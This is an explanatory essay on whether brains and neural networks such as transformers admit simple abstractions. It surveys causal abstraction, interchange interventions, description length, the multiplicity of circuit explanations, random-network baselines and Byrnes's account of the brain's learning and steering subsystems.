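# Whether brain-like AI systems can be understood through simplified abstractions

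## What would it mean to understand a brain-like system simply?

A neural network computes with a very large number of units that send signals to each other through connections of different strengths. Brains are neural networks, and so are the artificial systems behind most current AI. Evolution and experience shape the connection strengths in a brain, and a training procedure sets them in an artificial network, rather than a person choosing them by hand. Such networks can therefore work very well without anyone knowing how, and neuroscientists and AI researchers have both tried to find out afterwards.

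Researchers hope to find an abstraction, which is a description with fewer variables than the system has, chosen to keep whatever matters for some purpose. A road map, for example, is an abstraction of a county. It is less clear whether a trained network has any good abstractions, because ordinary training scores a network on its answers and little, if at all, on how easy it is to describe.

### Artificial neurons and how they learn

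The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe, with steps that the programmer writes and the computer follows. An artificial neural network learns from examples instead. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes it as a large collection of nodes, or "neurons", joined by weighted couplings.

Each artificial neuron does a small piece of arithmetic, which *Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging* sets out. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols,

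a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and a the neuron's activation. A common choice for f, called ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. Raise the second input to 2 and the total falls to −1, so the activation is 0.

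Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce algebraically to a single one. Training starts from roughly random weights. The procedure feeds in an example, measures the output's error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate these effects across many layers. Repeating these steps over an enormous number of examples produces the trained network.

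In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield studied a network of 30 nodes with 435 connections. A network of 100 nodes was too large for the computer he had available. Large language models today can have more than a trillion parameters (weights and biases).

### Neurons in the brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A neuron receives chemical signals, called neurotransmitters, on branching arms called dendrites. Some signals push the cell towards firing and others hold it back. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down a long fibre and releases neurotransmitter onto the next cells. The junctions between cells, called synapses, are roughly equivalent to the weights in an artificial neural network. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that synapses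 strengthen with use.

Artificial neural networks never closely resembled brains. They descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that treated the neuron as a switch, either on or off. The historian of science Matthew Cobb calls that framework "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. His counterexample is a maggot neuron that signals when the body stretches too far. The cell has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the body stretches, so its signal is graded rather than simply on or off.

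A table of weights has no obvious place for the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators are slower neurotransmitters that spread widely through the brain and change how whole circuits behave for seconds or minutes, so the same wiring can act differently from one moment to the next. Brain cells also vary widely. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* compares two atlases that group mouse brain cells by the genes active in them, one with 5,322 groups and the other with 5,030.

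Dendrites also do much more than add up inputs. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a dendrite that produces an electrical pulse when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. No single artificial neuron of the kind above can do this, whatever its weights, because if each input alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) measured the gap between the two kinds of neuron by training artificial networks to imitate one cortical neuron. The imitation took five to eight hidden layers, as Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) report in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. When a class of receptor that amplifies inputs arriving together was removed from the neuron, a single hidden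 layer was enough. Biological and artificial neurons are therefore rather different, and even one brain cell may be hard to describe simply.

### The transformer

Language models use a type of network called a transformer, which handles text as tokens (words or fragments of words). *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a series of layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In its basic training, the model predicts the next token in huge amounts of text.

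Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. Their hidden units, called MLP neurons, are artificial neurons in the sense given above.

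The residual stream connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It holds a list of numbers for each token. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

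The stream is crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers per token, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. This is one reason Elhage and colleagues expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret. Superposition, a widely discussed proposal, holds that networks handle such crowding by storing features as overlapping directions. The other reason is that one could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust all the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so a single number in the stream need not stand for anything. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural candidates for units of description, though they may not each have a describable role.

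### Which systems count as brain-like

People use "brain-like" in at least three ways. The broadest covers any system that computes with many connected units shaped by learning, including every ordinary neural network. It is hard to call a transformer brain-like in any stricter sense. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as surprisingly powerful and notably un-brain-like, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. The broad sense is still the useful one for asking about simplicity, because brains and transformers both have a great many learned connections, which make them hard to understand simply.

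In a narrower sense, "brain-like" describes artificial networks that copy a particular feature of the brain. Designers may connect each unit to only a few others, or give units positions in space and penalise long connections. Others build spiking networks. The most common spiking unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, accumulates charge from its inputs, loses some of it over time, and emits a pulse when the charge crosses a threshold. Patel and colleagues describe chips made for such networks, including Intel's Loihi, which can adjust its own weights as it runs. According to Quanta Magazine, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University copied the brain's variety by programming artificial neurons to fire at different rates, and found that they learned better.

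The remaining usage refers to a future general AI built on the learning principles of the human brain, which Steven Byrnes calls "brain-like AGI" in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*.

### Three levels of explanation

A simple description of a brain-like system could apply at any of three levels, which the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 and Keller and Eisenmann summarise. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, including how it represents information. The implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure.

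Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which is the right operation because a customer's bill should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up. The algorithm might be the one children learn at school, where they write the prices in decimal digits and add each column from right to left, carrying as they go. The implementation might be toothed wheels or a chip. A mechanical register and an electronic one can solve the same problem with different algorithms and implementations, so someone who has taken the wheels apart may still not know what the machine is for.

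Language models are a harder case for this scheme than they first appear. Engineers know the hardware, wrote the software that carries out the matrix multiplications, and chose the training objective. But, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, the models show abilities that nobody could predict from these facts, because the facts are too general. The training objective is to predict the next token, which does not specify what the trained model computes when the text is a sum. The matrix multiplications have the same form whatever the model has learned, so knowing them is like knowing that a till contains wheels without knowing how it carries the one.

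### Near-decomposability

The usual way to study a large mechanism is to take it apart and examine the pieces. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon worked out when this is legitimate. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, or modules, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups.

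Simon's example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from each other. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. This abstraction from cubicles to rooms works because the walls between rooms insulate better than the partitions within them.

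Solving a problem in parts can greatly reduce the work. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly should expect to need about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about five hundred attempts. Studying a system module by module reduces the work in a similar way, if the system has modules.

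Simon grants that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but argues that natural systems commonly are, because complex things evolve faster out of stable intermediate parts. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a later reprint of the paper, finds this a little optimistic because real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy. These connections are nonlinear, so the effects of even seemingly minor ones are hard to predict. Transformers lend some support to this concern, since the residual stream allows any component's output to influence every later component. Nothing in the architecture isolates groups of components from one another, so any isolation must come from the weights learned in training.

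### What people ask of an explanation

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand an artificial network if a researcher already knew every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and every example the network was given. The answer depends on the goal, which may be to predict what the system will do, to predict the effect of an intervention such as switching off a neuron, or to find an explanation simple enough for a person to grasp.

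An explanation can easily meet some of these demands and fail others. If one boiler heats two well-insulated rooms, a thermometer in the left room predicts the temperature in the right room very well, and the rule "the right room follows the left" is easy to grasp. But if someone opens a window in the left room, the thermometer drops and the right room stays warm. The rule gets this intervention wrong because the boiler, not the left room, was heating the right room. A simulation of every air molecule in the house would correctly predict the effect of opening the window, but nobody could hold it in mind.

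As with the molecular simulation, anyone with a trained network's weights can compute its output for any input, and can change any neuron and run it again. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept this but say that nobody they know understands how such networks work. They think a meaningful explanation has to be compact. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has such an explanation, because three rules are enough for unbeatable play across its 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing the board game Go well. How compact an explanation must be depends on the reader, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that some future superhuman intelligence might understand a network that no person can.

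### Where the simplicity might be

Even with the demands fixed, there are four places to look for something simple, and finding it in one gives little reason to expect it in the others.

A simple learning rule may produce a complex network. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network, however, has millions of weights.

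A single unit may be simple because a short formula describes how it works, or because a person could say in a sentence what it responds to. An artificial neuron has a one-line formula, but the formula doesn't show what the neuron will respond to after training, or whether that can be described so briefly. For a neuron in the brain, even the formula is long.

A circuit is an intermediate level of description between the single unit and the whole system. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit in a language model as a sparse part of the model's computational graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The graph's nodes may be whole MLP layers and attention heads (the parallel components of an attention layer), or finer parts, such as individual neurons. Even if each circuit is small and readable, the model as a whole could still be baffling if it has a great many circuits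 or if they interfere with one another.

Finally, the whole system may have a short summary even though its parts do not. The standard example is a gas. No one can track all its molecules, but temperature, pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict and control it accurately. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarized this way, because each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of events as far back as the animal's birth, while gas molecules are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering.

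## How can a good simplification be told from an arbitrary one?

A good summary of a gas still works after someone heats or squeezes the gas. Similarly, researchers want a change to a description of a neural network to have the same effect as the matching change to the network. They also want the description to be short, and they can measure its length in bits. These standards rule out many bad descriptions, but a description can do well on both and still be wrong about how the network works.

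### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed system and a simpler model of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build it up as follows. There is a low-level system L, such as a network with all its activations, and a high-level model H with fewer variables. A map τ translates states of L into states of H. Another map, ω, translates interventions on L, such as fixing some activations at chosen values, into interventions on H. The core condition is that for every permitted intervention i,

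τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

A good simplification must give the same result under two procedures. The first is to intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. The second is to translate the intervention first, then apply it to the simple model and run that. The rule that the right room's temperature follows the left's fails this test when someone opens the left room's window.

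Setting activations to arbitrary values may push a network into states it never reaches by itself. Researchers therefore often use interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that a certain group of neurons stores the partial sum S = a + b. On the input (1, 2, 3), S should be 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S should be 9 and the output is 15. Researchers then run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the group's activations with those recorded on (4, 5, 6). In the simplified model, changing S from 3 to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the claim has passed a test. If it still outputs 6, the claim is wrong.

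However, passing one such test is weak evidence. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if the group stored b + c or a + c. Copying from (10, 20, 30) distinguishes the three cases, because the output would be 33 if the group stored a + b, 51 if it stored b + c, and 42 if it stored a + c. In practice, researchers swap activations between many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the simple model's.

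The map also has to specify where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which the network's variables fall into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the simple model, with an optional group for leftovers. Each group has its own function that turns activations into a value. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network that receives two pairs of items and checks whether both pairs match or both differ. For the pair x₁ and x₂, one hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the items are equal; otherwise exactly one is positive. The map only has to check whether the two activations are equal, which reduces two numbers to one yes-or-no variable, "same".

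Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work on the same task, Geiger and other collaborators could not find groups of neurons in a trained network that played these roles. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations so that each new axis was a weighted sum of many neurons. An interchange intervention can then swap the value along one axis and leave the others unchanged. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the rotation for which the effects of these swaps best match the simple model.

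### Counting the bits

A complete copy of a network would pass every intervention test, but description length penalises such copies. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a description plus the number needed to correct its errors.

A table of 100 single-digit answers takes about 332 bits to write out, since each digit has ten possible values and so takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If a rule that takes 50 bits to state gets 95 of the answers right, five need correcting. Each correction must give the answer's position in the table (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits) and the right digit (3.32 bits), which takes about 10 bits in all. The rule and its five corrections together take about 100 bits, less than a third of what the full table takes.

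The same accounting shows when a more complicated rule is worth having. Adding 30 bits to the rule lowers the total by about 10 bits if it removes four of the exceptions, but raises it by about 10 if it removes only two. How accurate the description should be also depends on what it is for, and someone who can accept 95% accuracy may prefer to leave out the corrections and keep the 50-bit rule.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this trade into an objective for explaining networks. They treat the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis:

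L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second is how much correction the explanation needs to reproduce the network, so it is small when the explanation is faithful. Statisticians usually minimise the sum, because their data are noisy and a perfect fit would mean fitting the noise. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues keep the two terms separate. The user sets a limit on error, and the best explanation is the least complex one within that limit.

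The error limit applies to each part of the network that the explanation covers, as well as to the final output. Someone who has only the explanation of a part must be able to reconstruct what that part does within that limit. This excludes explanations that produce the right answers by a different method from the network's. It also excludes empty explanations such as "this part computes a mathematical function", which is true of every part but isn't enough to reconstruct what any of them does.

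An explanation's objective complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and the wiring between them, and its subjective complexity is the number needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues propose to lower the objective complexity by rewriting the network into simpler parts that do the same thing. For example, a network that names animals and their colours may mix the two jobs together in all its components, while an equivalent network has one component for each job. Such a rewrite does not improve the explanation if it adds more bits of interpretation than it saves in parts and wiring, as when it saves 200 bits of wiring but the new parts take 300 more bits to explain.

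Nobody can measure the subjective share directly, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression with this code always improves the explanation, but only if the code ranks networks in the same order as people's actual difficulty in understanding them. That condition is an assumption about people that the proof cannot establish. They state the goal clearly but leave automating the search to future work.

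### Many explanations of one network

The function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could show which steps a trained network takes.

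Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, so they ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, requiring the labels to agree with the activations from layer to layer. The average circuit had about 536 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543.

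They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They required perfect interchange-intervention accuracy and still found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

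These networks are tiny and their tasks very easy, so much of their capacity may be spare. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, so it might be more constrained too. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

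Some of this ambiguity comes from redundancy, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The network still works if either node is switched off. A circuit containing only A, one containing only B and one containing both all reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and a preference for small circuits does not decide between A and B. But if someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1, and a circuit containing only B cannot predict this. Of the three, only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention.

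More varied interventions can therefore rule out some of the rival simplifications. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish them, and the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed the interchange test.

Whether this matters depends on what one wants to claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. But someone who says that the network computes XOR by one route rather than another needs evidence against the other route, and these tests did not provide it.

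### How flexible may the map be?

Rotations let a map use combinations of neurons, and the definition of causal abstraction also allows a map to transform the activations in any other reversible way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial with no limit on the map, because any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of practically any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that some setting of each layer would produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

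The adding network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose it adds b and c first and never computes a + b. Its activations still differ for every input, so a flexible enough map can recover a, b and c from them and compute a + b as one of its own coordinates. When an experimenter changes that coordinate, the map converts the change back into activations that make the network output 12. The network then seems to use a + b, even though only the map computes it.

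The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. On the task of comparing two pairs, their non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy in a small network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task matched randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with perfect accuracy. These models were untrained, and the two smallest sizes cannot do the task even after full training. However, one algorithm for the pairs task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the trained map was too small.

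The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Linear maps are also plausible because a later layer can easily use information that is available as a weighted sum of activations. But a linear map would miss information that some networks store non-linearly. For example, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that, when trained to repeat a sequence, encode a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector.

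Another option is to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy. This fits well with description length, since a map that does all the computation itself should take a long description. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much weight each should get, and note that researchers had the same unresolved argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

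Another check is to try the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, their non-linear map failed. Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of check the most important. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contorted map, because the map in principle gives control over the network, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. If a child really compares two pairs by checking each pair for sameness, and succeeds with shapes and faces, the child should also succeed with arrows. A map fitted to one narrow set of inputs gives no reason to expect similar success on new kinds of input.

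Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose a rule that no competent English speaker follows: use a singular verb after "the man next to the counter" and a plural verb after "the woman next to the counter". They found a linear map that made a language model appear to follow it.

A simplified version needs only two directions in the model's activations. Let g record the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n control the verb, 0 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so n is 0 in both sentences. The same activations can be described by g + n and g − n, which are both −1 for the man and both 1 for the woman. If we copy g + n from the woman's sentence into the man's and leave g − n alone, then g + n = 1 and g − n = −1. This means g = 0 and n = 1, so the model now prefers "are". The swap changed n, even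 though n was the same in both sentences, because g + n combines two directions that are unrelated in the model.

The same thing happened with a more plausible rule than the gender rule. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, might store whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found one that controlled the answer as predicted. However, when the researchers removed the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely much on this "carry" variable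 to add, though not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

*Parasite Features* also describes a way to spot these cases. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that distinguishes the inputs is also the direction that changes the output. In the two spurious cases, these directions were at right angles.

### Explanations of untrained networks

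In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods can produce plausible results on randomly initialised networks. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can look sensible even after someone scrambles the classifier's weights. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, find apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

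The most direct remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network and see whether the trained one does better. If B is the number of random copies, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Probe results can look much weaker when the baseline is a randomly initialised network instead of guessing. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early transformer. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The words themselves probably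 carry much of the information, and it survives passing through random layers, so a comparison with guessing credits the network with information that was already in its input.

Another experiment found structure that a random baseline could not fully explain. It tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The model's initial word vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the random networks was very clear. Training had added some geographical structure, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

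Researchers can use other baselines to test narrower questions, such as by scrambling a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should report how much error remains in the best explanation and how much the result varies with the data and random seed. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

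Most of these checks take little effort, so there is little excuse for omitting them. However, they do not solve the XOR problem. A random baseline can show that an explanation depends on training, but two incompatible explanations of the same trained network may both pass that test.

### From a test result to a mechanism

The review experiment also illustrates the difference between what a network represents and what it uses. A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that neuroscientists met this problem first. They can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers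 have to change or remove it and check whether later computations change as expected.

Even then, an effect on behaviour does not show what the part was doing. When researchers briefly silence one song region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. In the adding network, for example, the claim "this group stores a + b" predicts a particular number, unlike "this group matters for addition".

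They also advise treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, because a method for finding neurons will yield neurons, and one for finding circuits will yield circuits, whether or not the computation is organised that way. Comparing interventions can help test the choice of unit. In mice preparing a movement, neurons in both halves of a frontal motor area are active before the animal moves. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both halves, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay before the movement. Evidently, each half could hold the plan by itself and restore it in the other, which recordings from either half alone would not have shown.

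## Are the learning rules simpler than the trained network?

Researchers can describe the procedure that produced a network instead of the finished network, and that description is often much shorter. Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists should take the same approach to the brain, by asking how it learns to work rather than how it works.

### A short recipe and a long result

The code for an object-recognising network is about a hundred lines long and mostly specifies an architecture (which units connect to which), a loss function (how to score errors) and a learning rule (how to change the weights). Students can learn what each part does, then vary it and see what happens.

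Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test of whether someone understands a network's trained weights. Someone with a good compact account of how the network recognises objects should be able to write a program that does the same job without training. In 2019, nobody could do this for object recognition or Go.

Whether such an account exists depends on compressibility, or how short a description can be and still work. The three rules for noughts and crosses are enough to avoid defeat. Go seems to have a long tail of rules, so the ones left out of any short list still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording estimate about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go, based on 800 moves with 100 options each. A rule that excludes half of these games still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷.

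A game can, however, be compressible even if it can be played out in a huge number of ways. In Nim, where players take counters from heaps, one short rule of binary arithmetic gives perfect play however large the heaps are. Better evidence that Go is hard to compress is that people have long tried to distil it into instructional books, with little success.

Image classifiers have also been hard to compress. As of 2019, researchers could not readily get a network for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the amount of detail in the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. People know roughly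 30,000 categories of object and probably store more than a megabyte of information about their language.

The code is short largely because it leaves out the training data. By the standard of description length, a hundred lines of code do not describe the trained network, because nobody could reproduce its weights without the data and the random starting point. Lillicrap and Kording accept this. They propose dividing an account of the brain into compact principles, which are the rules of development and learning, and incompressible data. They conjecture that the principles are far easier to understand than the resulting connections.

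### How much the genome can specify

Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes, and much of it is redundant. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, 600,000 times as much as the genome could hold. The genes must therefore contain rules for building a brain, with experience and chance supplying the remaining detail.

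The human genome's small size is good evidence that the developmental rules are compact compared with the adult brain. It is weaker evidence that the brain learns most of what it can do, because a short rule can also produce a lot of orderly wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its ten nearest neighbours" would specify 860 billion connections in a human brain. The genome's 750 megabytes could also still hold far more than anyone can keep in mind.

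### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the simple learning rules are in particular parts of the brain. He sets out the theory in a series of posts revised in January 2026. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which make up over 90% of the human brain by volume, start out producing signals that are no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only by learning. Byrnes calls these three regions the Learning Subsystem.

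On this view, the genes supply the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, so the brain does not start as a blank slate. Similarly, the designer of an artificial network may choose an elaborate architecture and still start the network with random weights.

The remaining part, the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate reactions and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. *Two subsystems* explains why the brain needs both. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey. The genes cannot attach this reaction to the right neurons in the visual cortex, because learning determines which neurons will represent such a shape. The brainstem therefore has its own visual system, with a bird detector wired directly to a circuit for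 running away. Differences in steering could also explain why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. For example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a human's might reward gaining social status.

### Building a brain and understanding one

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that engineers could build a general AI on the brain's principles without first working out how neurons implement them. Evolution can select any mechanism that works, however strange. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of just 37 logic gates. It performed its task in ways no engineer would have planned, apparently including electromagnetic coupling between components, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes expects many brain circuits to be at least as hard to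 understand.

But Byrnes also thinks that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write ordinary code to do it. For example, neuroscientists still cannot fully explain a small circuit in lobsters that produces a rhythm, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes is most confident of this for the cortex, where any useful process should help with prediction or choosing actions. He is less sure about the brainstem. An instinct might help in 500 situations that our ancestors commonly met and do harm in 499 others, so it would have no simple purpose to describe.

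Byrnes even expects the key principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons. After one reader objected that "key operating principles" must mean something different in the two cases, Byrnes clarified that the goal for humans is to account for an identifiable set of abilities, such as conversation and invention, while the goal for the worm is to account for every way its nervous system helps it survive and reproduce. Byrnes is therefore comparing an easier question about humans with a much harder one about worms. The comparison supports the claim about building AI, but it is no reason to think that a human brain is simpler than a worm's.

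### Does the whole cortex learn in the same way?

There would be much less to understand if every part of the cortex ran roughly the same algorithm, a hypothesis called cortical uniformity. Byrnes points out that cortex with six layers grades smoothly into cortex with three. This would make sense if evolution had varied the settings of one algorithm, whereas two unrelated algorithms would probably have no useful intermediates. If the hypothesis is right, it also supports learning from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, language and movement, and a single algorithm could do all of these after training on different inputs with different feedback.

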